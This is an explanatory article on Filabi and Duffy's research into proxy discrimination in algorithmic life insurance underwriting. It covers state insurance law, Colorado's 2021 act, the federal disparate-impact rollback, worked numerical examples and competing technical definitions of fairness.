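# Azish Filabi on proxy discrimination and fairness in life insurance algorithms

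## What kinds of discrimination does US law allow a life insurer?

Azish Filabi is a lawyer and business ethicist who directs the Cary M. Maguire Center for Ethics in Financial Services at The American College of Financial Services. She was formerly counsel at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. With Sophia Duffy, a lawyer and accountant, she wrote the white paper *AI, Ethics and Life Insurance* (2021) and a 2022 article in the *Journal of Insurance Regulation*. She also co-wrote *Adaptable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on AI systems whose behavior can change as social values do. Everything below about the 2022 article comes from Filabi and Duffy's own presentation of it and from the College's summaries.

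Filabi and Duffy argue that a life insurer's model can discriminate by race without receiving race as an input, because other data can stand in for it. This is called proxy discrimination. Such a model does not necessarily break the law, because insurers routinely classify customers and US insurance law prohibits only some of the ways they do it.

### Underwriting and why it discriminates

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure an applicant, in which risk class and at what price. A risk class is a group of people whom the insurer expects to have similar claims. Insurers have traditionally assigned applicants to classes using largely medical evidence, such as health records, family history and blood samples. They have begun to supplement or replace some of this evidence with external consumer data, which is non-medical data from outside the application, such as credit history, purchases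 or social media activity. Applicants get a faster decision, perhaps without a blood test, and insurers save money.

Filabi and Duffy use the term "AI-enabled underwriting" for underwriting in which algorithms produce the data inputs, the decision or both. The term is deliberately broad and includes a human underwriter who relies on a score from an outside vendor's model. They point out that many vendors do not disclose the details of their algorithms. The term does not imply a machine that reasons like an underwriter, and Filabi and Duffy wrote in 2021 that no such system was in use. They also see a benefit in the technology, because lower costs could bring life insurance to households that now go without it.

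Insurers charge different people different prices because a single price can drive away healthier customers. Suppose a one-year policy pays $100,000 on death, and an insurer covers two groups of 1,000 people. If one person in the healthier group and five in the other die that year, expected claims are $100 per person in the healthier group and $500 in the other. A single price of $300 covers the total only while both groups buy in equal numbers. The healthier customers are paying three times what they cost, so a competitor can lure them away at $150. The remaining customers then cost more than $300 each on average, and the insurer loses money.

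This happened to nineteenth-century societies that failed after selling life insurance without basing rates on age, according to an actuarial standard quoted in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (2020). Nat Shapo, an insurance lawyer at Katten Muchin Rosenman and a former regulator, wrote the paper for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators.

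*Actuarially fair discrimination* is charging people different prices because their expected claims differ. Traditional insurance law defines *unfair discrimination* as treating people of equal risk differently. In a 1996 case against Metropolitan Life, which Shapo cites, a federal court in New Hampshire gave a working version of this rule, saying that an insurer's practice must rest on actuarial data or on the company's "actual or reasonably anticipated experience" of the risk. The words "reasonably anticipated" matter in life insurance because many policyholders die decades after they buy. An insurer that starts using a new kind of data therefore has few death claims of its own to check it against and must rely on a forecast.

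The link between a factor and the risk does not have to be causal. When Florida's insurance commissioner tried to ban sex, marital status and school grades as factors in insurance pricing because none of them caused losses, a state appeals court in 1983 refused to require causation and made predictive accuracy the test. The American Academy of Actuaries later told the NAIC, as an example, that past accidents do not cause future ones, but drivers who have had accidents will, as a group, have more.

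### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In civil rights law, a protected class is a group defined by a trait, such as race or religion, on which the law restricts different treatment. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of that trait, as when an insurer turns down applicants because they are Black. *Disparate impact* is disproportionate harm to a protected class from a neutral practice, whatever its cause or intent. Suppose an insurer charges more to applicants with low credit scores. A credit score is a facially neutral factor, meaning it does not mention a protected trait. If Black applicants have lower scores on average, they will pay more on average, and the practice has a disparate impact even if nobody at the company considered race.

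Such an impact is not automatically illegal, even where the law provides for disparate-impact liability. The doctrine grew out of employment cases, beginning with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and for decades it also appeared in federal credit rules. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, reproduces the old credit wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under that wording, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means.

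Under an actuarial test, an insurer that has shown that a factor predicts claims does not have to consider whether another factor would predict them as well with less harm to a protected class.

### A patchwork of state rules

The states mostly decide which of these tests binds a life insurer. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation to them, and a federal law does not displace a state's insurance law unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. The Federal Insurance Office, created in 2010, monitors the market but does not regulate insurers. Filabi and Duffy add that courts have not applied the public-accommodations rules of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to life insurance underwriting. Those rules bar a business from refusing service because of race or religion.

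State laws commonly prohibit unfairly discriminatory rates in general terms. Filabi and Duffy interpret this as ruling out factors that have no relation to risk, or only a remote one. Some states also ban or limit specific factors. In an appendix, Filabi and Duffy tally how states and territories treated nine factors in life underwriting.

| Factor | Share of states and territories (2021) |
|---|---|
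| Race | 24% prohibit |
| National origin | 24% prohibit |
| Religion | 20% prohibit |
| Gender | 2% prohibit; 98% expressly permit |
| Age | 24% generally restrict; 76% expressly permit |
| Sexual orientation | 25% prohibit; 4% strongly limit; 73% generally restrict |
| Genetic information | about 30% expressly permit; 50% generally restrict; under 20% limit or prohibit |
| Credit score | about 25% expressly permit; 75% generally restrict; under 10% limit or prohibit |
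| Zip code | 78% generally restrict; 16% have some limits; 2% prohibit |

"Generally restrict" means that the factor falls under the general rule and is lawful if it tracks risk. The numbers date from 2021, and the appendix draws mainly on two law review articles, one from 2014 and one from 2020. Several rows do not sum to 100%. Sexual orientation comes to 102% and zip code to 96%, and the rows for race, national origin and religion show only prohibitions. The label "prohibit" is loose because it also covers some general limits on using a factor when an insurer issues, renews or cancels a policy.

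Only 24% of jurisdictions expressly prohibited race as a factor, so little of the protection against racial pricing in life insurance came from express state rules. This does not mean that insurers in the other 76% were pricing by race, since life insurers no longer collect race data at all, as Filabi and Duffy note. Shapo calls bans on race, religion and national origin "common", which seems inconsistent with the 24% figure. The most likely explanation is that Shapo was writing mainly about home and car insurance, where the NAIC's model rating law contains such a ban.

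Filabi and Duffy consider the patchwork itself a fault, because an applicant's protection depends on where the applicant lives. Their main legal criticism is of the general rule, which lets an insurer justify a factor by showing a statistical relation to risk but sets no minimum strength for that relation. They write that "no standards or thresholds exist regarding the factor's effectiveness."

That gap did little harm when insurers used a short list of medical factors, since smoking or heart disease would meet any sensible standard. It matters with large datasets. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 10 in 1,000 people with a certain shopping habit die over some period, against 10.3 in 1,000 people without it. In a sample of 10,000 people per group, chance alone could easily produce the difference. With a million per group, the difference is about 2.1 standard errors, which passes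 the conventional 5% test of significance. An insurer could then truthfully report a statistical link to mortality for a factor that shifts expected claims by 3%. A program that tests 1,000 worthless factors will also find about 50 that pass the same test by chance.

The criticism holds up, although some state rating laws do contain a standard in words. Under Louisiana's, which Shapo quotes, rates should reflect differences in loss "with reasonable accuracy", and Nevada's prohibits a rate that clearly fails to reflect them equitably. In September 2020 an NAIC task force also advised officials who review insurers' predictive models to obtain a "rational explanation" for each variable, meaning a plausible account of how it relates to real losses, and to look harder at any variable without one. These standards address overall accuracy and plausibility, but none sets a minimum strength for the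 link between a variable and losses, and most of this material concerns property and casualty insurance. New York had gone furthest for life insurance when Filabi and Duffy wrote. A 2019 letter from its regulator put the burden on insurers to show that external data were not unfairly discriminatory, but it kept the existing definition of that phrase.

### "There is no third step"

In a paper dated November 11, 2020, four months before the white paper, Shapo defends the system that Filabi and Duffy find inadequate. Shapo had clients in the industry but presents the analysis as personal. The paper mostly concerns property and casualty insurance, but Shapo says in a footnote that its basic arguments could also apply to life insurance.

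On this reading the law works in two steps. An insurer must price by expected cost, so any factor that predicts losses is fair. Legislatures then make exceptions for factors they judge socially unacceptable despite their predictive value. These exceptions can be narrow. Florida restricts the use of foreign travel in life insurance, and a model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state legislators, stops insurers from counting medical debts in collection against a customer's credit. "There is no third step," Shapo writes, so no state's unfair discrimination law applies when a neutral factor happens to fall heavily on a protected class.

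Shapo's argument is partly historical. McCarran-Ferguson gave the states about three years to regulate insurance before federal antitrust law would apply to whatever they had left unregulated. Federal antitrust law included the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts sellers from charging buyers different prices for the same goods without a difference in cost. The states hurried to pass their own rating laws, and Shapo concludes that "unfairly discriminatory" in those laws meant what it meant in Robinson-Patman, a price difference not based on a difference in cost.

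The textual argument is stronger. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that antidiscrimination statutes cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's state of mind. State insurance laws typically forbid classifications "based on" race. Shapo takes that phrase to describe a state of mind, and adds that an insurer can hardly classify people by a trait it does not know. There is also a practical argument that insurers and regulators can know what is allowed under one objective standard with a list of exceptions, whereas a test of impact would leave every factor open to challenge.

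Shapo's account of the law in 2020 is close to Filabi and Duffy's own description of the general rule. Filabi and Duffy write that neutral factors could lead to unlawful discrimination, but they name no state life insurance rule that makes an insurer liable for disparate impact alone. The two sides disagree mostly over whether the rule is good enough. Shapo's weakest support is a 1996 brief in which the NAIC told the Supreme Court that disparate impact "overthrows" state insurance laws. The brief concerned the federal Fair Housing Act, as Shapo acknowledges, and by August 2020 the NAIC had adopted AI principles under which companies should avoid proxy discrimination against protected classes. Those principles have no legal force, but they suggest that regulators were not satisfied with the two steps.

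Parts of the industry still hold Shapo's view. In 2025 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, argued that a disparate-impact standard would itself produce unfairly discriminatory rates because prices would no longer follow costs, according to Insurance Journal's *States' AI-Related Legislation Aimed at Insurance Is 'Unfounded,' Says NAMIC*.

### Colorado's definition

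Eight months after Shapo's paper, Colorado wrote a law that does not fit it. The governor signed *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) on July 6, 2021, and the legislature's own summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), gives September 7 as the date it took effect. The act forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race or color, religion, disability, ethnic or national background, sex, sexual orientation, or the gender a person identifies with or expresses. More to the point, it redefines unfair discrimination to include a use of external consumer data, or of a model built on such data, that meets three conditions:

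- the data or the model correlates with one of those traits;
- its use results in "a disproportionately negative outcome" for the group;
- that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

The Colorado act's definition of unfair discrimination doesn't mention intent. Unlike the exceptions on Shapo's list, which each single out one suspect factor, the act applies the same test to all external data, including credit scores, locations, purchasing habits, home ownership, education, occupation and court records. Shapo had accepted that legislatures may override actuarial fairness, so Colorado was within its rights even on that view. But Shapo had also urged policymakers to avoid imposing such a sweeping standard on risk-based pricing.

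Because of the third condition, the law doesn't ban disparate impact outright. Suppose a model using credit data charges one racial group 20% more than others on average, and the group's expected claims are 12% higher. Under Shapo's reading, the insurer only has to show that credit data predict claims, without comparing the groups. Under the most natural reading of Colorado's definition, the higher claims justify 12 points of the gap but not the other 8. If the group's expected claims were also 20% higher, the insurer would have a good defense, no matter how much the higher prices hurt that group.

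The Colorado act sets no numerical standard either. "Reasonable correlation" is about as loose as the standard that Filabi and Duffy criticized, and the legislature left the insurance commissioner to write rules on how insurers may show that they have tested their models. For ordinary underwriting, insurers may still use medical, family history, occupational, disability and behavioral information that bears directly on mortality. They need not test that information unless it goes into a model that also uses external data. The act does not require insurers to ask applicants their race.

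### The comparison with credit

Filabi and Duffy wrote in 2021 that the law was better suited to addressing discrimination in lending than in life insurance, because banking regulators already had provisions for analyzing both disparate treatment and disparate impact, including in decisions made with AI. Federal rules also required lenders to collect race-related data, while life insurers had no such data.

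The part about impact is now out of date for much of consumer credit. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. According to the bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendment removed the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, and stated that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Other agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

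Regulation B now prohibits only intentional discrimination. The new official commentary, which NCLC quotes, still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected trait if someone designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people by that trait. NCOIL's staff drafted a very similar definition of proxy discrimination for insurance in 2020. Shapo thought that definition was a reasonable starting point if the legislators insisted on having one.

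The legal dispute is similar too. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. NCLC argues that those words, the law's history and fifty years of consistent interpretation all support liability for discriminatory effects. The CFPB holds that the text does not provide for such liability. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau, because the act lacks the language that usually supports such claims. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have brought a challenge in federal court in Washington. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed another challenge on October 29, 2026, which Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*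 (2026).

Credit law still differs from insurance law. Borrowers can bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and some states allow such claims in other lending. The two fields also still differ on data collection, though the difference was never as clear as the white paper suggested. Regulation B limits the collection of some protected information as well as requiring some for monitoring, and in May 2026 the CFPB reduced what small-business lenders must report. But Filabi and Duffy can no longer cite federal credit regulation in general as a model for addressing discriminatory effects. For credit cards and car loans, Regulation B is now close to Shapo's account of insurance law, while Colorado's insurance statute covers outcomes regardless of intent.

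## How can a model that never sees race discriminate by race?

Filabi and Duffy write in their white paper that historical discrimination has left communities of color with less access to credit, lower credit scores and disproportionately severe penalties in the criminal justice system. Credit and criminal records reflect these outcomes, so an insurer that buys those records gets data that differ by race, even if every entry is accurate and none mentions race.

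In their example, an underwriting model uses two facially neutral factors, criminal history and consumer credit information. Applicants with a particular combination of the two can be more likely to be Black or Hispanic, because credit data can stand in for income and criminal history for race. If the model associates that combination with higher risk, the insurer charges these applicants more or declines them. In financial terms the insurer has only responded to a risk, but the social effect of either response could be to leave people without affordable coverage.

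This sequence can occur without a programming error or ill will. The American Academy of Actuaries' *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (2025) similarly states that algorithms do not create bias, but the data behind them can lead to unintended bias in the results.

The example doesn't explain why the combination would predict deaths. It might do so only because it identifies race, and death rates differ by race for other reasons. Or debt and imprisonment might shorten the lives of anyone who experiences them. The insurer's prices could look much the same in both cases, but only the first would be proxy discrimination under the definition the white paper adopts.

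### Two invented cases

Some invented numbers show the difference. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and the law forbids the insurer from using group membership. The insurer can see whether an applicant's file contains a flag, which 10% of A and 30% of B have. Prices in this example are expected deaths per 1,000 people a year.

In case one, 2 per 1,000 die each year in group A and 3 per 1,000 in group B. The flag makes no difference to anyone's risk within either group, but it still helps a model that sees only the flag predict deaths. The 400 flagged applicants include 100 from A, with 0.2 expected deaths, and 300 from B, with 0.9. That is 2.75 deaths per 1,000, compared with 2.44 for the 1,600 unflagged applicants. The correlation is real and would pass a test of predictive accuracy, but it exists only because three quarters of flagged applicants belong to group B. A flagged member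 of A pays a premium based on a risk of 2.75 per 1,000, although their true risk is 2.

Without the flag, everyone would pay 2.5. Adding it raises the average price to 2.53 for B and lowers it to 2.47 for A. The shift is small because a single flag is a weak sign of group membership. Ten such flags, independent within each group, would move the averages to about 2.72 and 2.28, much closer to the 3 and 2 that an insurer would charge if it used the group openly. Banning one of the ten would only bring the averages back to 2.70 and 2.30, so a regulator who removes the most obvious proxy from a large dataset may do very little to narrow the price gap.

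In case two, the flag itself raises deaths from 2 to 3 per 1,000 in both groups. The model charges flagged applicants a price based on 3 deaths per 1,000 and everyone else a price based on 2. Group B pays more on average because more of its members have the flag, so the model has a disparate impact. But the flag is not acting as a proxy for race, since flagged applicants in both groups have the same risk and pay the same price.

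| | Case one: flag only tracks the group | Case two: flag itself raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| Price with the flag | 2.75 | 3 |
| Price without the flag | 2.44 | 2 |
| Average price, group A | 2.47 | 2.1 |
| Average price, group B | 2.53 | 2.3 |
| Effect of the flag once the model also sees the group | None | Unchanged |

The gap between the groups is larger in case two, so the size of a price gap does not show whether the model uses a proxy for race. The last row of the table does show this, but an insurer without data on race cannot calculate that row directly.

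Case one also uses the flat price of 2.5 as its baseline. Group B's average price of 2.53 is still well below its expected claims of 3, so an insurer could say that B is undercharged. The choice of baseline depends on what fairness means, which can't be calculated from these figures.

### Three definitions of proxy discrimination

The white paper takes its definition of proxy discrimination from two law professors, Prince and Schwarcz. Their *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) defines it as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected class and whose usefulness comes at least partly "from the very fact that it produces a disparate impact". A firm can discriminate this way without intending to, since it may know only that a factor works, without knowing why.

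*AI-Enabled Underwriting Brings New Challenges for Life Insurance* (2021), the American College of Financial Services' summary of Filabi and Duffy's research, omits the second condition. It defines proxy discrimination as a neutral factor disproportionately affecting a protected class, which is disparate impact.

David Eckles, a professor of risk management at the University of Georgia, gave a committee of state legislators a much narrower definition of proxy discrimination in April 2021. According to NCOIL's *Draft Minutes* (2021), he said that it differs from disparate impact because a proxy is a factor that the insurer *intentionally* uses as a substitute for the protected class. He conceded that this is very difficult to prove.

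| Definition | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz: disproportionate harm, and the factor is useful because of it | Yes | No |
| The College's summary: disproportionate effect only | Yes | Yes |
| Eckles: disproportionate harm, and deliberate use as a substitute | No, unless the insurer chose the flag to target group B | No, unless the insurer chose the flag to target group B |

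Eckles's version fits the history of the term, since Prince and Schwarcz's standard example is redlining, in which banks and insurers covertly refused Black customers by refusing to serve mostly Black neighborhoods. But Eckles's version fits machine learning badly, because a program that searches thousands of variables for correlations with claims can produce case one without anyone choosing the flag for its link to the group.

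The College's version has the opposite problem. The College writes in its summary that many states prohibit proxy discrimination, which under its own definition would mean that they prohibit disparate impact in insurance. But Prince and Schwarcz write that state insurance laws generally do not provide for disparate impact liability. The two-part definition is the most useful of the three because it separates the two cases without requiring anyone to determine an insurer's intent.

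Filabi and Duffy do not keep strictly to the definition they quote. Their credit and criminal-history example shows how the data could correlate with race, but not that the data would predict deaths for that reason. Later in the white paper, they write that incarceration data may be accurate and even highly correlated with life expectancy, and still produce biased results because of the social conditions behind the data. If imprisonment itself shortens lives, this is an example of case two. Their concern therefore includes some disparities that do not involve proxies.

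### When a model will rely on a proxy

Prince and Schwarcz illustrate their definition with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims by standing in for genetic information, since members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. The higher prices fall mainly on Black applicants, but they think this is probably not proxy discrimination by race, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race.

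They argue that proxying is almost inevitable when a forbidden trait contains information that no permitted data can supply more directly. For example, if an insurer may not use the result of a test for the Huntington's disease gene, a sufficiently powerful model will use family history or visits to a support group's website as proxies. The same happens when the real cause is known but hard to measure. Sex predicts car accidents partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and most insurers have had no good measure of careful driving. Devices that record sudden stops could provide one, which would reduce a model's need for proxies for sex.

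But if a trait predicts an outcome only because it stands in for something measurable, a model can use that measurement instead. An employer's model that lacks data on height might use a proxy for sex, but inferring sex would not improve its predictions once it had applicants' heights.

Race in life insurance may be closer to the height example than to the Huntington's gene. For the Facebook example, Prince and Schwarcz assume that variables such as income and access to healthcare can explain differences in life expectancy between Black Americans and others. If so, a racial proxy would improve predictions less once insurers had good data on those variables, so more data could reduce proxy discrimination. Black applicants could still pay more because prices would then depend on income and access to healthcare, but that would be case two. If some of the causes are hard to measure, racial proxies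 will remain useful for prediction.

By the same logic, removing medical evidence matters as much as adding new data. An insurer that replaces blood tests with shopping records loses a direct measure of health, and proxies can take its place.

Filabi and Duffy also describe a problem that does not depend on proxies. Models built on behavioral data will probably reflect the habits and health of white urban and suburban populations, who produce more of the data. The white paper cites Pew figures showing broadband use in 79% of white households, 66% of Black households and 61% of Hispanic households. A model can be less accurate for people its data cover poorly, even if it cannot infer their race.

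### How responsibility gets lost

Filabi and Duffy presented the argument to state legislators at a hearing in Las Vegas on March 5, 2022. According to NCOIL's *Draft Minutes* (2022), Filabi described a chain that runs from data aggregators to algorithm developers to the insurer. The aggregators collect records of purchases, internet searches and other behavior and look for patterns in them. The developers sometimes work inside the insurer but often at an outside vendor. Filabi said that credit scores and criminal records were not new to underwriting, but that companies could now combine them more easily with each other and with social media and medical records.

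Financial regulators have limited authority over the companies at the start of the chain, so they go to the insurer, which often cannot see inside a vendor's model. The aggregators and developers know more, and Filabi thought they were probably best placed to fix any problem.

In case one, the aggregator would sell the flag, the developer would find that it predicts deaths, and the insurer would receive a score. All three could truthfully say they had never considered anyone's group. Duffy told the same hearing that a system could start to infer race or gender and recommend a higher price without the insurer realizing it.

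The problem is mainly that insurers lack knowledge, and only partly that the law has a gap. New York's 2019 letter already made life insurers responsible for data and systems they bought from others, but an insurer that doesn't know how these work may be unable to meet that responsibility.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing the start of the chain. When Louisiana senator Robert Mills asked whether there were three data aggregators or 300, Filabi had no figure and guessed it was somewhere in between. A year earlier, Peter Kochenburger, an insurance law professor at the University of Connecticut, had told NCOIL that it was surprisingly difficult to find out how insurers use criminal history.

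### "Mistakes" instead of "algorithm bias"

At the 2022 hearing Filabi said that "algorithm bias" was not a good way to think about these problems in insurance, and that she and Duffy preferred to talk about mistakes and risk management. NCOIL's minutes give three categories:

- *Category mistakes* are wrong or mislabeled data. Facial recognition software might classify a nonsmoker as a smoker.
- *Process mistakes* are faults in the design of the algorithm. A designer might treat irrelevant data as relevant, or unintentionally include data that the law forbids, such as national origin in many states.
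- *Social implications* arise when the data are accurate and their use is legal, but the results raise questions about who gets the benefits of insurance.

Filabi did not explain the preference at length, but asked of each mistake in the examples how anyone would find it and who would be accountable. Those questions suggest a reason. A mistake happens at a particular point in the chain and someone can usually correct it, while calling it "bias" can start an argument about motives. Insurers also already have departments for managing risk.

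The first category works well, and it covers a case Kochenburger had described, in which a court seals an arrest record but a model keeps using the old entry. The second is less clear. Filabi's example of possibly irrelevant data was membership in a Facebook group for African American breast cancer survivors, but many members have presumably had cancer, which is highly relevant to mortality. The better objection is that membership reveals medical history, and probably race, from a source the applicant never meant an insurer to use.

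Proxy discrimination does not fit neatly into the scheme. In case one, the flag is accurate, it predicts deaths, and the insurer has not used forbidden data. The problem could count as a process mistake if "relevant" means relevant for the right reason. Otherwise it belongs under social implications, which Filabi describes as involving no mistake. The vocabulary may make insurers more willing to discuss the subject, but it is least helpful for proxy discrimination, the central problem in Filabi and Duffy's work.

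### What has anyone measured?

The white paper illustrates a risk but does not test a working model. It supports the historical part of its example with an article from the investment company Acorns and an NAACP fact sheet. The disparities in credit and criminal justice are well established, but the steps that lead from them to a life insurance price are a hypothesis.

Prince and Schwarcz, whose article supplied the paper's definition of proxy discrimination, are cautious about one of the same factors, credit information. They call it plausible, "if not empirically supported", that credit information in car and home insurance works as a proxy for race or income. But they say much of the available evidence points to another explanation, that it measures how careful people are.

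Other evidence from car insurance is less reassuring. Julia Angwin, then editor-in-chief of the news site The Markup, told NCOIL in 2021 about an earlier investigation for ProPublica. It compared quotes for one fixed customer, a 30-year-old female teacher, with insurers' payouts by zip code in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. Where there were disparities, premiums in minority neighborhoods rose with payouts, but in whiter neighborhoods they fell at the high end of the payout range. In one Chicago comparison, the base rate for property damage was $753 in a heavily Black area and $376 in another, although payouts differed by only $12 over three years. The investigation found a disparity but did not establish its cause, because average payouts are a rough guide to an individual driver's risk and it did not examine the insurers' models.

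Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, come much closer to measuring the proxy itself. They start from an identity that describes any accurate price calculated without the protected trait:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P(d | x), summed over all groups d

Here x is the permitted data about a customer, μ(x, d) is the expected claims of a customer in group d with those data, and P(d | x) is the chance that a customer with those data belongs to group d. In case one, the price for a flagged applicant is 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.75. The model never calculates the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, but its price is the same as if it had.

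The remedy is to replace P(d | x) with weights that are the same for every customer. Lindholm and colleagues count a price as free of proxy discrimination if it has the form c + Σ μ(x, d) · v(d), where c is a constant and the weights v(d) are not negative, add up to at most 1 and do not depend on x. Their score is the average squared distance from the actual prices to the nearest prices of that form, divided by the variance of the actual prices. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 1 in case one and 0 in case two. A second measure, the share of price variation that group membership explains, is 6.25% in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

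They applied both measures to a large motor insurance portfolio from around the turn of the century, with 41,608 claims over 165,511 years of coverage. The unnamed insurer recorded customers' ethnicity for monitoring but did not use it to set prices. The researchers replaced the names of the five ethnic categories with random numbers. Group 1 had about 36 claims per 100 years of coverage, and the other groups had between 23 and 26.

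A neural network that did not use ethnicity had a proxy score of 0.00277, so proxy effects accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in its prices. Ethnicity explained 6.4% of that variation, and still 5.3% after the researchers removed the proxy effects. Most of the difference between groups in this portfolio therefore seems to resemble case two.

The total effect was small but concentrated. The score peaked sharply among drivers of about 20 in group 1. Much of the effect came through one rating factor, which the researchers left unnamed for commercial reasons. One level of that factor applied to 17.1% of group 1 and to no more than 1.8% of any other group, which makes it a real version of the invented flag. For some customers at that level, the price exceeded the nearest proxy-free price by as much as 0.06 expected claims a year, compared with a portfolio average of about 0.25. Two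 other factors slightly reduced proxy discrimination, so deleting every factor correlated with ethnicity could make it worse.

Lindholm and colleagues show that the mechanism operates in real insurance data and that a portfolio-wide average can conceal it. Their results do not show how large the effect is in American life insurance. The portfolio is old, it uses conventional rating factors such as age, vehicle and location, and car accidents have different causes from deaths. A life insurance model might rely on proxies more if it uses thousands of external variables, or less if it uses good medical evidence.

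A search found no comparable measurement in life insurance. Two obstacles are that life insurers lack race data and that deaths are much rarer than car accidents. At the invented rate of 2.5 deaths per 1,000 people a year, a life insurer would need about 100 times as many years of coverage as the motor study to observe as many claims. Colorado may eventually produce some evidence. The reinsurer Gen Re's *Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance* describes a plan for life insurers there to test their own underwriting for racial discrimination and report the results to the state.

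## Which meaning of fairness should an insurer's model meet?

In case two of the earlier example, the insurer uses no proxy, yet group B pays more on average than group A because more of its members have a flag that actually raises the risk of death. This is fair if a fair price is one that matches risk, but unfair if fairness means that both groups have the same access to insurance. Filabi and Duffy appeal to both ideas and to two others, without ranking the four.

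### Four meanings

The first meaning is actuarial fairness. In their white paper, Filabi and Duffy describe a "fair" price as one based on a consumer's actual behavior, so that it matches expected claims. The nearest technical criterion is *calibration*, which the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing* (2025) adapts from yes-or-no predictions to prices:

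average claims of A's members who pay price p = average claims of B's members who pay price p, for every p

Elsewhere the white paper describes fair pricing as "equitable rates to similarly situated customers", whatever their race. Huang and Xin, in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, call this *individual fairness*. One version requires similar policyholders to pay similar premiums, and someone has to decide which similarities count. Calibration alone does not guarantee individual fairness. In case two, an insurer could charge every member of A 2.1 and every member of B 2.3. Each price would match the average claims of the people paying it, but the insurer would be openly pricing by race, and a member of A and a member of B with identical files would pay different amounts.

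The white paper also mentions "fairness tests" that compare a model's error rates for Black and white customers. The technical counterpart, *equalized odds*, requires an insurer that accepts or declines applicants to decline the same share of each group among people who go on to survive, and likewise among those who go on to die.

Filabi and Duffy's fourth and broadest meaning of fairness is a financially inclusive market, which covers access to insurance, financial education, suitable products and the size of policies. They cite an estimate that Black-owned policies have face values about a third lower than white-owned ones in households with similar median incomes. The closest criterion is *demographic parity*, which requires the same average price or the same acceptance rate in each group. It fits only loosely, because a uniform price can still be too high for poorer households. The Casualty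 Actuarial Society suggests comparing premiums with income instead.

The technical names come from the statistical literature, not the white paper. Filabi and Duffy use "algorithm calibration" to mean tuning a model toward chosen results.

### Why one model cannot meet them all

As before, the insurer in case two bases its price on 3 deaths per 1,000 for flagged applicants and 2 per 1,000 for everyone else. In the version where it accepts or declines applicants instead, it declines everyone with the flag.

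| Meaning | Nearest technical term | Result in case two |
|---|---|---|
| Price matches expected claims | Calibration | Met: people who pay 3 die at a rate of 3 in both groups, and people who pay 2 at a rate of 2 |
| Similar customers pay similar prices | Individual fairness | Met, if "similar" means having the same risk |
| Equal error rates | Equalized odds | Not met: the insurer refuses about 10% of A's survivors and 30% of B's |
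| Financially inclusive market | Demographic parity (loosely) | Not met: average prices are 2.1 and 2.3, and acceptance rates 90% and 70% |

If the flag is the insurer's only information, only a flat price equalizes the two groups' average prices. With a price of f for flagged applicants and u for the others, group A pays 0.1f + 0.9u on average and group B pays 0.3f + 0.7u. These are equal only when f = u. A flat price of 2.2 covers all claims but matches no applicant's risk. On a $100,000 policy, unflagged applicants would pay $220 instead of $200, and flagged applicants $220 instead of $300. Group B would save $10,000 in total, but 700 of its 1,000 members would pay more.

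Equal average premiums can also hide overcharging of a minority. The Casualty Actuarial Society gives a hypothetical portfolio of 200 policies, 20 of which belong to a minority group. Losses average $900 for the minority and $1,250 for the majority. Under a pricing formula that ignores group membership, both groups pay $1,870 on average, which satisfies demographic parity. But claims equal 66.8% of the majority's premiums and only 48.1% of the minority's. When the society recalculates prices using group membership, claims equal 65% of premiums in both groups, and the average premium becomes $1,923 for the majority and $1,384 for the minority.

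Equalized odds is especially hard to apply usefully in life insurance because few people die in any one year. In case two, 997 of every 1,000 flagged applicants survive the year, so almost every refusal counts as an error. The insurer then refuses nearly the same share of survivors as of all applicants, so requiring equal error rates is nearly the same as requiring equal acceptance rates. The society says similarly of pricing in general that comparing customers by their actual claims means little when the vast majority have none.

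### What actuarial researchers recommend

Some recent work favors calibration. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes an audit of insurance products in Switzerland, rejects demographic parity and equalized odds as standards for premiums and defends calibration on moral grounds. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) applies a stricter version, which requires prices to match claims within subgroups as well as overall.

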